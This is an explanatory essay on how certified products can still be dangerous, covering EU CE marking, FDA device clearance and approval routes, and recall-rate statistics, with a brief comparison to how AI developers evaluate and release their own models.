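# When certified compliance and actual safety diverge in products and AI

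## What a safety certificate claims and how a certified product can still be dangerous

Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether a product meets stated requirements. The maker may do it alone, hire an outside laboratory or submit the product to a government agency. If the product passes, someone issues a formal statement saying so. In the broad sense, every such statement is a certificate, including one the maker signs for its own goods. Toys, kettles, cars and pacemakers all go through some form of conformity assessment before sale, and every year authorities find that some products that passed are dangerous.

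In one notorious case, breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) carried the CE marking, which lets a product circulate freely in the European single market, but turned out to contain industrial-grade silicone gel that endangered patients' health. Cases like this led the Netherlands Court of Audit to ask, in *Products sold on the European market* (2017), how products that break EU rules come to be sold with the mark.

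By putting the CE (*Conformité Européenne*) mark on its implants, PIP declared that they met every EU requirement that applied to them and that the proper assessment procedures were complete. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product law (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), says that the manufacturer makes this declaration on its "sole responsibility", even where an outside assessor has taken part. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2017) says in its summary that a CE marking is no guarantee of safety. Whether a product is safe depends on how well the EU requirements, and the checks against them, cover the ways it can hurt someone.

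### From legal requirement to recall

European product law starts from "essential requirements", which lawmakers write in general terms. For example, the Toy Safety Directive of 2009 requires that toys and their parts not present a risk of strangulation. That requirement is too general for a laboratory to test a toy against, so the technical detail comes from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. The Dutch auditors counted more than 3,500 of these standards in 2016.

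Makers can prove conformity without following these standards, but they have a strong reason to use them. Under *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), the template for most CE legislation, authorities presume that a product built to an officially listed standard meets the legal requirements which that standard covers. KAN, the German occupational safety and standards commission, warns in *Presumption of conformity* that official listing does not guarantee that a standard deals with all the necessary aspects. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that large companies are overrepresented on the committees that write the standards, small firms and consumer groups are underrepresented, and Dutch government bodies usually attend only informally. Drafting takes years, and some innovative products do not fit the existing standards.

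Next, for a complex product made in series, an assessor often examines one specimen that represents the planned production and issues a certificate for the type. EU law calls this EU-type examination. After this single examination, the factory's output only has to match the approved specimen, and nobody has to check it against the legal requirements again. This saves a great deal of money, but any hazard the assessor overlooks in the specimen will be present in every faithful copy.

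Once it has the evidence, the maker compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the mark. How closely production is then checked varies widely, depending on which of EU law's eight assessment modules, lettered A to H, lawmakers have chosen for that class of product. Under module C, the maker alone checks that its output matches the approved type. Under module D, a notified body (a private or public organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products before sale) inspects the factory's quality system. Under module F, the notified body tests either every unit or a statistical sample. The Blue Guide in the Official Journal of the European Union treats these procedures as legally equivalent though technically different, and advises lawmakers to pick the least onerous one that suits the hazard.

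A buyer cannot tell these differences by looking at the product. A number beside the CE marking identifies a notified body that took part in the production phase, but no number is shown for a body that examined only the design. A CE marking without a number may therefore mean that an outside body examined the design, or that the manufacturer declared compliance without any outside examination.

The duties of importers and distributors are mostly paperwork. An importer must check that the manufacturer has carried out the right assessment and drawn up the technical file, and a distributor must check that the product has the mark, documents and instructions. Importers test samples only when the risk seems to call for it.

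After products go on sale, public authorities are responsible for checking them, which is called market surveillance. In the Netherlands five inspectorates share this work, and the Dutch auditors found that they devoted only a very small part of their money and staff to it. The inspectorates also had trouble estimating how many products they were supposed to monitor. Other EU member states are stricter or laxer, and goods that enter through one country can be sold in all of them. A product with no recorded problem may therefore never have been inspected.

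When a maker or an authority finds a hazard, the result may be an alert, a recall or both. An alert is an authority's published notice that a product is dangerous. A recall, in the broad sense, is any action to retrieve, repair or correct products that have already been sold and are unsafe or break the rules. EU law uses the word more narrowly, for getting a product back from its end users, and uses "withdrawal" for stopping goods that are still in the supply chain. This difference matters when comparing European and American records, because a US car recall usually means a free repair.

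The European Commission plans to revise its rules on standards, CE marking and market surveillance together in a "European product act", which it had not adopted as of June 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

### Four regimes compared

Regimes differ mainly in who gives the verdict and what that person compares the product with.

| Regime | Who gives the verdict | What the verdict rests on |
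|---|---|---|
| EU self-declaration with CE marking | The maker | The maker's own checks and technical file, set against EU requirements |
| EU assessment by a notified body | The notified body, for design, production or both; the maker still signs the declaration | Examination of a specimen, of finished products or of the factory's quality system |
| US vehicle self-certification | The maker | The maker's "reasonable care" in certifying to federal minimum standards |
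| US medical device review | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 510(k) clearance: similarity to a device already on sale. Premarket approval: laboratory and clinical evidence on the device itself |

In the United States, no government office approves a car model before it goes on sale. The *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that the maker certifies each vehicle and fixes a label to it, normally by the driver's door. On a passenger car, the label must give the month and year of manufacture and declare that the vehicle meets every federal safety, bumper and theft prevention standard that applied when it was built. In a Federal Register notice, NHTSA (2020) described its standards as a minimum threshold that a vehicle must reach. The same notice reaffirmed that the official test procedures govern the agency's own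 compliance tests, and that a maker can certify a vehicle without designing it so that those tests can be run.

US law also requires makers to keep their products free of safety-related defects, a duty separate from the standards. A maker that finds such a defect must report it within five working days, even if the product is certified. A car can therefore meet every federal standard and still be recalled. Products with no certificate can be recalled too. NHTSA told a seller of add-on seat covers that no standard applied to them, so the seller had nothing to certify, but under the agency's general rules such equipment can still be recalled if it proves defective. Anyone who counts vehicle recalls without making these distinctions will blame certification for hazards it never covered.

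The FDA reviews medical devices before sale, through routes with quite different requirements. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the 510(k) standard as "comparative". The applicant shows that a low- to moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no new questions of safety and effectiveness.

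Comparing a new device with its predicate, the earlier device used as its benchmark, will not reveal a hazard that the predicate already has and nobody has noticed. The FDA responds that its reviewers also weigh safety and performance data, in submissions that now average over 1,000 pages, and that it can remove unsafe predicates from the list. It has removed 1,758 since 1976, 84% of them since 2012. This is somewhat reassuring, but the removals also mean that the agency came to regard those devices as unfit benchmarks for new ones.

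Premarket approval is the stricter route. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, it applies to devices that sustain life, are very important in preventing harm to health, or pose an unreasonable risk of injury. The applicant must submit laboratory studies of properties such as toxicity, wear and shelf life, as well as clinical investigations in patients. Of the four regimes, this one comes closest to a direct assessment of whether the product is safe. But the FDA's finding concerns the device's intended uses, and doctors and patients may use it in other ways.

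### Misses and how to count them

A miss is a hazardous product that passes its assessment. Misses come about in different ways, which an invented electric kettle can illustrate.

- Wrong pass: the standard requires the kettle to switch off when it boils dry, this one does not, and the laboratory passes it anyway.
- Gap in the requirements: the kettle meets every clause of the standard, but no clause deals with steam from the spout, which scalds the user's hand.
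- Later change: a year after approval the maker buys a cheaper plastic for the handle, and the new handle softens and comes off.

The two cases also need different remedies, since more careful testing would catch the faulty switch but do nothing about the steam. In Europe the cases can be hard to tell apart because the essential requirements are so broad. A toy with a dangerous cord may fully satisfy the standard and still break the directive's rule on strangulation. For judging an assessor, it makes sense to count only the requirements specific enough to test, which are usually those in the standard. The toy is then a gap, because it satisfies the standard and is still dangerous.

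The law firm Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) summarises the current European test for when a change to a certified product calls for a new assessment. The modified product counts as new if the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, the hazard has changed or the risk has grown, and someone then supplies the product on the market. The kettle with the cheaper handle may well meet that test. But the first to decide whether to reopen the assessment is the maker, which changed the handle to save money.

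The miss rate is the share of hazardous products submitted for assessment that pass it. The recall rate is the share of approved products that are later recalled. People often quote the recall rate as if it were the miss rate, but the two can differ widely. Suppose makers submit 1,000 products, of which 50 are hazardous, and the assessor stops 40 of these and passes 10. The miss rate is 20%. If authorities later discover and recall 6 of those 10, the recall rate is about 0.6%, or 6 of 960 approved products. Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 products were hazardous and the assessor passed them all. The miss rate is 100%, but if authorities again discover and recall 6, the recall rate is still 0.6%.

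To work out an assessor's miss rate from a recall rate, an analyst needs to know how many hazardous products the assessor turned away and how many dangerous ones remain undiscovered. Recall records contain neither number. The FDA reports that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year are subject to a class I or class II recall, but nobody can calculate from that figure what share of hazardous devices its reviewers let through. Changes to a product after certification also make the two rates differ. The kettle was safe when the laboratory tested it, so its recall counts toward the recall rate but not the laboratory's miss rate.

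### Where AI models stand

Developers of advanced AI models have their own versions of these documents. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour before release, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its users. In a system card, the developer reports those evaluations and its conclusions about safety at release. A safety case goes further by giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways wrote safety cases long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Most AI models are released on the developer's own assessment and carry no certificate in the legal sense. Outside testers sometimes take part, but usually at the developer's invitation and without the power to withhold approval. The exceptions are mostly AI systems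 inside products that already need approval, such as medical devices, and those that the EU AI Act requires to undergo conformity assessment.

Of the four regimes, self-declaration is the most similar to AI safety evaluation, with one large difference. A toymaker declares conformity to requirements that others have written, whereas an AI developer often chooses both the tests and the pass mark. In that case, a wrong pass means that the model crossed the developer's own danger threshold and the evaluation missed it. If the developer never set a threshold for the harm, the requirements have a gap, and the developer is responsible for both the gap and the pass.

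## Choosing the records and linking each recall to a certificate

A recall rate is the number of approved products recalled divided by the total number approved. Public recall databases rarely supply either number, because authorities set them up to warn one another and the public. Before using a database, an analyst needs to know who files the entries, what triggers them, whether they identify a certificate, and whether anyone has counted the approved products.

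| Record | Who files | What triggers an entry | Certificate details | Count of approved products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Safety Gate | National authorities, partly on reports from businesses | Action against a dangerous non-food product | No reliable record | None |
| EU market-surveillance database (ICSMS) | National authorities | A documented check, whatever the result | Not among the required items | None, but it does include products that passed a check |
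| US vehicle recalls | The maker | A safety defect or a breach of a federal standard | The maker must certify every vehicle, but some equipment needs no certificate | No list of approved models, because no office approves them |
| US medical device recalls | The maker reports and FDA staff enter the data | Removal or correction of a device that breaks the law | The analyst has to match the device to the FDA's clearances and approvals | Partial, because many low-risk devices are exempt from review |
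| US consumer-product recalls | The maker, with the Consumer Product Safety Commission | A hazard that the maker or the agency has identified | Not normally in the public notice | None |

Safety Gate, called RAPEX until 2018, is the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products. According to the European Commission's *The Safety Gate Rapid Alert System in 2024* (2025), authorities in 30 countries use it, and Commission staff validate each alert before it appears on the public site. Medical devices, medicines and food have their own alert systems, so Safety Gate does not cover cases like the PIP breast implants.

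ICSMS, the Information and Communication System on Market Surveillance, is mainly a working tool for inspectors. Using it was voluntary when the Dutch auditors studied it, but since July 2021 authorities have had to enter the information set out in the European Commission's *Article 34(4) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2021). As a rule of thumb, any check that an authority would document individually belongs in the database, even if the product passed. A quick look along a supermarket's toy shelf for missing CE marks doesn't, unless the inspector finds a problem. The required information includes test reports, injury reports and corrective action, but not the product's certificate.

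Because ICSMS includes products that passed, it can be used to calculate a failure rate among the products checked. That rate does not represent the whole market, since inspectors look for products likely to break the rules. The European Commission's *Market surveillance* scoreboard says ICSMS data help authorities target riskier products, and cautions that part of the growth in investigations since 2019 is due to under-reporting in the early years.

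### Why the headline totals mislead

In 2025 national authorities filed 4,671 Safety Gate alerts, the most since the system began in 2003. *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026) puts cosmetics at 36% of the total. Cosmetics carry no CE mark, so the total is not a count of CE marking failures. Almost eight in ten of the cosmetics alerts concerned BMHCA, a synthetic fragrance that can harm the reproductive system. This one ingredient accounts for roughly 1,300 alerts, more than a quarter of the total. The EU banned it in March 2022, so the same cosmetics sold in 2021 would not have broken the ban.

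Alerts also rise when authorities monitor products more closely. The annual total went from 2,117 in 2022 to 4,137 in 2024, and the European Commission attributes the increase to stronger enforcement, mainly closer monitoring of cosmetics. The Commission has an interest in this explanation because it runs the system, but the breakdown by product supports it. Alerts for toys, electrical appliances and motor vehicles stayed fairly stable while alerts for cosmetics rose.

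Differences between countries have a similar effect, because a country with few alerts may have safe products or few inspectors. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that Spain, Hungary and the United Kingdom filed the most alerts on CE product groups between 2005 and 2015. It also found that Poland had the equivalent of 2,477 full-time inspectors, while Malta, Ireland and Romania each had fewer than 50.

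An alert also does not correspond to a fixed quantity of goods. The European consumer organisation BEUC points out in *New data on unsafe products should lead to regulatory enforcement and update* that nobody can know how many units each alert covers. Adding the 5,794 follow-up actions of 2025 to the alerts would count many products more than once, because a follow-up usually means that another country has acted on a product already in the system.

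Inspection figures need the same care. Inspectors at Irish customs examined 10,318 pieces of radio equipment in 2025 and found 6,517 (63%) non-compliant, according to the *Product Safety Unit Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ComReg, Ireland's communications regulator. Of the non-compliant products, 78% had no CE mark, so they are poor evidence about how well conformity assessment works. The other 1,400 or so had the mark but were non-compliant for other reasons. The faults ComReg lists are missing declarations of conformity, model numbers and manufacturer details, none of which shows that a device is dangerous. ComReg also opened 47 fuller product investigations that year, and it reports six sales bans and one recall.

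The Netherlands Court of Audit tried to isolate the CE-marked part of the European record. Its auditors downloaded the RAPEX file, kept the product groups that CE law covers and counted 8,779 notifications for 2005 to 2015, about 800 a year and half of all notifications. The Court describes these products on its website as "bearing a CE marking", but the wording in its report *Unravel the system behind CE marking*, "subject to the CE system", fits the method better. The auditors sorted by product group and did not verify a certificate for each item, so the count would include a toy with a forged mark or no mark at all. One product can also have more than one notification. Dutch and German inspectors tested the same toy in 2015 without knowing of each other's work, which resulted in two notifications.

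Even a perfect count could not have been turned into a rate, because there was no denominator. The Dutch inspectorates made 3,722 checks or investigations of CE products in 2015 but could not say what share of the market that was. One of them told the auditors that about six million containers of non-food goods arrive from China each year and that it can examine about 300, or one in 20,000. The auditors also cite the European Commission's view that it is impossible to say what proportion of products on the market is non-compliant, because so many offenders are never detected.

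The failure rate among inspected products is a poor substitute. For 2010 to 2013, it was over 30% for toys and 55% for construction products, but inspectors chose which goods to look at, and the failures include incomplete compliance as well as danger. The rate is therefore weak evidence about an average toy with a valid certificate.

### Weaknesses in the US device record

In *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The data are easier to work with than Safety Gate's because they come from a single national system and give a reason and a risk class for every recall, but they still have serious gaps.

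The largest weakness of the recall records is that they depend on manufacturers, which identified the problem themselves in 96% of the recalls. The FDA identified it in the other 4%, and has not ordered a recall since 1992. If a company overlooks a hazard or keeps quiet about it, the records may have no entry for it. In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had burned people's skin, and that the manufacturer had not reported the burns as the law requires. The recall began in December 2024 and might not have happened without that inspection. FDA officials told GAO that they are short of staff and that work on recalls takes time away from routine inspections.

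Each year the FDA also receives 2 to 4 million reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, but it relies on manufacturers, hospitals and patients to send them. The agency has acknowledged that this reporting is incomplete, late and too sparse.

The FDA tracks both recall events and recalled products, and one event can cover many sizes and models of a device. GAO counted events. Counting products instead will give a higher rate from the same recalls, so the numerator and denominator have to use the same unit. The total of more than 190,000 distinct devices in use in the United States is a poor denominator for approved products because it includes devices in the lowest risk class, most of which are exempt from 510(k) review.

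Recalls also vary in seriousness. Class I recalls, the most dangerous kind, made up 9% of the total, while 88% were class II and 3% were class III. In one class III recall, a company had printed the date of manufacture on a breathing circuit's packaging instead of the expiry date. We can learn little about the FDA's review of the device from this labelling error.

Dates and status need checking too. FDA staff enter much of the data by hand, and GAO had to discard recalls whose later stages were dated before the recall began. Of the recalls it kept, 62% were still open. The FDA missed its three-month target for closing completed recalls 74% of the time, so an open recall may concern a device that the manufacturer repaired long ago. Officials added that finding the root cause can take a long time, so any judgement about why a device failed may need revising after the first notice.

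### Six questions for each recall

To link a recall to a certificate, a coder can work through these questions in order, writing "cannot tell" wherever the evidence runs out.

1. **Was the product subject to assessment?** If not, it drops out of the count. Cosmetics leave the European data here, and devices exempt from premarket review leave the American data.
2. **Was there a valid certificate for this version?** The coder needs a certificate or declaration that names the model on sale. A CE mark is not enough, because anyone can print one. If a notified body's number stands beside it, the coder should ask that body what it examined. One recall in GAO's data concerned diagnostic devices that the FDA had never approved for the US market, so no reviewer had passed them and they were not misses.
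3. **Who issued it?** Without this answer, an analyst may blame notified bodies for the maker's own declarations.
4. **Did the product meet the standard on re-test?** The best evidence is a test by an authority or an independent laboratory on the same version. A failure suggests a wrong pass, provisionally, until the coder has ruled out a later change.
5. **Did the standard cover the hazard?** If it did not, and the product passed the re-test, the case is a gap in the requirements.
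6. **Did anything change after approval?** The coder looks for a new material, component, supplier, software version or use. If the hazard came from the change, the case is a later change, whatever the re-test showed.

Questions 2 and 6 are distinct, though they can seem to overlap. Question 2 is whether the certificate was for this model at all, and question 6 is whether the goods sold under it had changed from what the assessor saw.

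To conclude firmly that a product was wrongly passed, a coder needs a certificate for the right version, a failed test and good evidence that nothing changed in between. Public alerts seldom include all of this, so many cases will end as "unknown", and they should stay in the total. If a coder sorts 100 recalls of certified products into 30 wrong passes, 20 gaps, 10 later changes and 40 unknowns, the true share of wrong passes could be anything from 30% to 70%. Dropping the unknowns would give 50%, but that figure is right only if the unknown cases resemble the others, and badly documented products may well be worse.

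Safety Gate will probably have many unknowns. In *Combating Unsafe Products*, Purves and Echikson graded 918 alerts from 2020 on eight items, such as brand, model number and a usable photograph, and only 14 alerts had all eight. Amazon and Rakuten funded the study, and online marketplaces have reason to blame poor alerts when dangerous goods stay on their sites. Still, it is easy to verify whether an alert gives a brand name. An alert could also lose marks for lacking recall instructions, which a coder doesn't need. The eight items did not include certificate details, so even all eight would not be enough to answer question 2.

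### Three cases

The Netherlands Court of Audit followed a portable gas cooker through its supply chain. The cooker had a new design, with the gas cylinder beside the burner instead of underneath it. After a series of accidents that caused serious injuries, the Dutch authority tested the cooker and found that, strictly speaking, it met the European standard. People had been using large pans, which spread heat over the cylinder, and the standard did not take this into account.

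Gas appliances need a notified body, so the answer to question 1 is yes. For question 2, the cooker displayed a notified body's number, but that body told the auditors it had only approved a similar design. This version therefore had no valid outside certificate, and the cooker should not count as the notified body's miss. The coder should still continue, because the answers to questions 4 and 5 show a gap in the requirements. A conscientious body that tested this cooker against the standard could have passed it. The case should be entered as "gap in the requirements, no valid third-party certificate", so that it can be used in a study of standards but is excluded from any score for assessors.

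A toy from the same audit is classified differently. Its manufacturer, which imported a component from China, judged that the toy complied with EU law when it went on sale, and several batches did comply. The manufacturer then gradually stopped checking incoming components and didn't notice when the supplier switched to another raw material. An official test later found far too much phthalate, a chemical that softens plastic. The case resembles a wrong pass up to question 5, because the toy was subject to assessment, the manufacturer had vouched for it, it failed the re-test and the rules covered the hazard. But the new raw material makes it a later change, and the weakness lay in the manufacturer's control of production.

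The toy also shows how easily a coder can link the wrong version. In November 2015 the auditors bought a toy with the same barcode as the one in the alert and found its phthalate content within the limit. It was a corrected version that the manufacturer was selling in leftover packaging. Someone who re-tested that sample and matched it by barcode would have concluded that the alert was mistaken.

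The last case is a silicone baby teether from a July 2020 alert, which Purves and Echikson gave 30 points out of 100. The alert had a clear photograph, a description of the danger and an order to recall the teether from users, but no product name, brand, model number or barcode. The answer to Question 1 is uncertain because it depends on whether the law treats this teether as a toy. Question 2 cannot be answered from the alert, which gives no maker or model to match to a declaration or certificate. The teether stays at "cannot tell" unless the authority that filed the alert can produce its test report and the maker's papers.

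## Estimating how often approved products are later recalled

The gas cooker, the toy and the teether were all recorded because something had gone wrong, so these cases cannot show how many similar products caused no trouble. Studies that begin with a list of recalls have the same limitation. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined the 113 device recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most dangerous. Of these devices, 71% had come through 510(k) clearance and 19% through premarket approval, the stricter route. But about 99% of the devices that pass FDA review go through clearance, so it would account for most recalls even if the two checks were equally good. FDAnews' *Analysis Counters 510(k) vs. PMA Recall Comparison* (2011) reported a rebuttal that divided the 80 recalls of cleared devices by 16,522 clearances, giving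 a rate of 0.48%.

The same problem affects a study by Claudia See and colleagues, described in Healio's *Premarket research not conducted for many CV devices* (2024). Of 157 heart devices that had class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2013 and 2022, only 19.1% had gone through clinical testing before sale. The comparable figure for heart devices without a recall is missing. If it was also about 19%, testing made no visible difference. If it was 50%, tested devices were recalled far less often than untested ones.

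### Following every product from its approval

To calculate a recall rate, researchers have to start from the approvals. In a cohort study, they list every product approved in a given period and track each one in the recall database until its first recall or the end of the study. FDA records suit this method because the agency's recall database includes the number it assigns to each clearance or approval.

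The products in a cohort have been on sale for different lengths of time. Suppose an assessor approves 100 products two years before a study ends and another 100 one year before. Makers recall five from each group in its first year, and five more from the older group in its second. Dividing the 15 recalls by the 200 products gives 7.5%. But 10% of the older group had a recall within two years, and the newer group has not yet been on sale that long.

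A survival curve corrects for this by working out the risk one year at a time, using only the products still under observation. In the first year 10 of the 200 products had a recall, so 95% remained free of one. In the second year the researchers could still follow 95 products, of which 5 had a recall and 90 did not. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.95 × 90/95 = 0.90, so the chance of a recall within two years is 10%. In general, if *n* is the number of products under observation at the start of a year and *d* is the number with a first recall during it, then

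share still free of recall = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) …

Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier method and first used it to follow patients. It assumes that newer products will be recalled at the same rate as older ones were at the same age, which may be wrong if, for example, a generation of devices has switched to a new type of battery.

In *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, Maisel (2011) applied the method to devices cleared from 2003 to 2009. Of these, 98.4% were still free of recalls after one year, 92.6% after five years, and 91.5% after six. The risk of recall was highest in the first three years, at 1.6–1.9% a year, and fell to about 1% in years five and six, which adds up to about one device in twelve over six years. These yearly rates fit the FDA's statement that fewer than 2% of cleared devices a year have a class I or class II recall.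 In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that recalls of AI-enabled devices also cluster soon after clearance.

About half the recalls between 2003 and 2009 involved devices that the FDA had cleared before 2003. Dividing a period's recalls by its approvals, as the rebuttal to Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen appears to do, therefore compares two partly different sets of products. The result may be close to the true recall rate if the number of approvals hardly changes from year to year, but it cannot show how the risk of recall builds up as a product ages.

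### What the device cohorts found

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) tracked recalls until the end of 2019 for 28,556 devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017. Nine years after reaching the market, an estimated 12.6% of cleared devices had been recalled, compared with 32.0% of those with premarket approval. For class I recalls, the estimates were 0.9% and 5.8%. Only 310 devices had premarket approval, so the 32.0% estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 23% to 41%).

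The 11% recall rate counts each device once, at its first recall. Almost a third of the recalled devices were recalled more than once, so dividing the cohort's 5,362 recalls by its number of devices would have overstated the rate as 19%.

Two larger studies of cleared devices found almost the same share recalled. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) counted class I and class II recalls among 35,176 devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) compared plastic surgery devices with all other devices the FDA had cleared, 48,376 in all. All three studies used the same FDA databases and overlapping years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

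The newest evidence on high-risk devices comes from Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), who examined 193 devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023 in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*. According to Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, 68 of these devices had a serious recall by July 2025, and 20 had at least one class I recall. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, found a lower share among 373 devices that also received premarket approval. Their study included laboratory tests for microbiology and pathology, whereas Mooghali and colleagues studied only devices for treating patients.

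| Study | Devices | Years of approval | Follow-up | With a recall | With a class I recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everhart and colleagues | 35,176 cleared | 2003–2018 | To end of 2020 | 11.4% (class I or II) | Not reported separately |
| Dubin and colleagues, 2021 | 28,246 cleared | 2008–2017 | To end of 2019 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Dhawan and colleagues | 48,376 cleared | 2008–2023 | Median 9.6 years | 11.1% | Not reported for all devices |
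| Dubin and colleagues, 2021 | 310 with premarket approval | 2008–2017 | To end of 2019 | 27.1% | 5.2% |
| Dubin and colleagues, 2023 | 373 with premarket approval | 2008–2019 | To end of 2021 | 26.0% | 5.4% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 193 with premarket approval, for treatment | 2014–2023 | To July 2025 | 35.2% (serious) | 10.4% |

The percentages in the table are simple shares, not corrected for unequal follow-up, so they understate the long-run risk, and the gap can be large for new products. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) reports that 17 of the 160 devices (10.6%) authorised under an FDA programme for speeding up promising technology had a recall by mid-2025. That share looks similar to the ordinary rate for cleared devices, even though the programme is only about ten years old and most of its devices have had much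 less time to be recalled.

In the study by Mooghali and colleagues, the median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. That figure covers only recalled devices, and it may rise as more of the newer devices reach the age at which slow faults appear. The main clinical studies behind these approvals lasted a median of 6 to 9 months, which is too short to detect a part that wears out in its third year.

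Recall rates also vary widely by type of product. In the 2021 cohort, 16.1% of radiology devices had a recall, compared with 2.6% of physical medicine devices. An estimate for a new product should therefore start from the rate for its type, if that type has enough products to make the rate reliable. Dhawan and colleagues found that 14.6% of implants and fixation devices in plastic surgery had a recall, but that was only 6 of 41 devices, and two fewer recalls would have brought the rate below 10%.

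A recall rate also gives trivial and serious cases the same weight. In Dhawan and colleagues' data, one recall involved two lasers whose console label lacked the required danger symbol, and another covered about four million tissue expanders with a textured surface linked to a cancer of the immune system. Counting only class I recalls excludes most of the trivial cases but also some serious ones. DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant had a class II recall, but Dubin and colleagues judge that it harmed public health much more than a surgical stapler cleared by the FDA in the same year, which had a class I recall. Bayer took its sterilisation device Essure off the market without a formal recall, so a cohort study would count it as a product without problems.

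### Why the stricter route shows more recalls

Among devices of the same age that had not yet been recalled, those with premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely as cleared devices to have their first recall. For a first class I recall, the ratio was 7.3. Dubin and colleagues had expected the opposite, because premarket approval requires clinical evidence and clearance usually does not.

The main explanation is probably that the devices themselves are riskier. Premarket approval is for products like pacemakers, where a fault that would be a nuisance in a powered wheelchair can kill. The gap is widest for class I recalls, as we would expect if similar faults do more harm in these devices. Mooghali and colleagues studied devices that had all gone through premarket approval, the stricter route, and found that 23.3% of those that support or sustain life had a class I recall, compared with 4.5%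 of the others. Because all of these devices took the same route, a difference between routes cannot explain this gap.

Closer monitoring may also lead to more recalls, because more data should uncover more faults. The FDA can require a maker to keep studying a device after approval, and 40.0% of the devices with such a requirement had a serious recall, compared with 22.6% of those without. But the FDA presumably requires these studies when it already has doubts about a device, so monitoring may not explain all of the difference.

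Part of the gap comes from the way the FDA numbers its decisions. A maker that significantly changes a cleared device needs a new clearance, which is counted as a new product, but a maker that changes a device with premarket approval files a supplement to the original approval. Any later recall is recorded under the original number, even if the change caused it. The 373 devices in the 2023 study had 10,776 supplements, or about 29 each. A single premarket approval in the comparison can therefore cover many versions of a device and include the recalls of all of them.

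Counting supplements as separate products instead lowers the estimated recall rate. In *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*, Dubin and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis by Day and colleagues of 20 large companies, in which recalls came to 17.8% of cleared devices and only 1.6% of those with premarket approval. Those companies alone supposedly had 7,789 devices with premarket approval, but the FDA approved about 31 original applications a year between 2008 and 2017. Dubin and colleagues reasonably suspect that Day and colleagues counted supplements.

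The supplements themselves may also add risk. In the 2023 study, each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. This does not prove the changes caused the recalls, since a heavily used device may receive both more improvements and more complaints.

None of this shows that premarket approval is a worse check than clearance. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar devices that went through different routes, but the FDA assigns the route mainly by risk.

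### When an approval rests on an earlier product

A 510(k) clearance can depend on a long chain of earlier ones. Device A serves as the predicate, or benchmark, for device B, then B for C and C for D. Even if each comparison is sound, D may differ greatly from A, and A may never have undergone clinical testing.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) used FDA records to trace the predicates of surgical meshes, which surgeons use to reinforce weak tissue. Dhawan and colleagues, citing that work, report that 97% of the meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 descended from six products sold before 1976, and that 16% had links to predicates that had been recalled. Zargar and Carr also examined the 11 meshes with over 100 descendants each. Two predated the 1976 device law and had no safety information on the FDA's website. Six others lacked the summary that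 the law requires. The remaining three had summaries that mentioned bench tests without giving details and presented no clinical data. The FDA may hold unpublished evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

If hazards pass down such a line, devices with recalled predicates should be recalled more often. Everhart and colleagues tested this with software that extracted the predicates from each clearance document. Devices that cited three or more predicates under recall at the time had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices that cited none. That is a large increase on the average recall probability of 11.4%, although the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points. Such devices made up only 0.8% of the total, and about 94% of devices cited no predicate under recall. Banning the use of predicates under recall would therefore prevent only a small share of recalls.

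Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, started with 156 cleared devices that had class I recalls between 2017 and 2021, so their study gives no overall recall rate. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 44% had relied on at least one predicate with a class I recall of its own. Devices descended from such predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a class I recall later.

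An inherited design fault would explain these results, but so would a shared product type. A new infusion pump usually has an older infusion pump as its predicate, and pumps in general are often recalled. Matching helps only to the extent that the controls are the same kind of device. Predicate counts also need careful interpretation. Everhart and colleagues found more recalls among devices that cited more predicates, but Maisel had already pointed out that many such applications cover several products, and each product is another chance for a recall.

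Even so, these studies give reviewers reason to check the recall history of any earlier product that a new product's approval relied on. The reviewer should ask whether the new design removes the fault behind each recall.

### Why a recall rate is not a miss rate

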